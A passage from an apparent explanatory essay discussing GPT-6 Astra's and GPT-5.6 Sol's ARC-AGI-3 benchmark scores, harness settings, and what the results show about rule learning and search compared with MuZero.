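A harness that discards part of the history changes which policies the system can carry out. An agent that works out a rule and then loses its reasoning may have to work it out again. OpenAI had encountered this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because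 it treats their models alike. TNW points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls this effectively human parity on the benchmark. The result is strong evidence that a system can now learn the rules of a new game quickly and plan with them. But unlike MuZero, which started from nothing, Astra had already learned from a vast amount of text, which gave it a strong prior about how games tend to work. A player can also restart a level after a mistake, so the benchmark does not test how an agent copes with traps.

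The scores are much weaker evidence about search. They depend on the number of actions taken in the game, and a system can use fewer actions either by searching a good model before it moves or by recognising at once what to do. The reasoning setting is the closest equivalent here to the number of simulations in MuZero. Turning it off lowered Astra's score by only about three points, which resembles MuZero's good play in Atari with a single simulation. But a score of 99.9 per cent is too close to the maximum to show how much reasoning would help with harder games, and a large network may do some search internally without writing any reasoning.

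ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics down as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. A conventional search program could plan with rules like these. One could test whether Astra plans with them by changing a rule in its notes so that a different chain of actions becomes best, then checking whether Astra switches to that chain.
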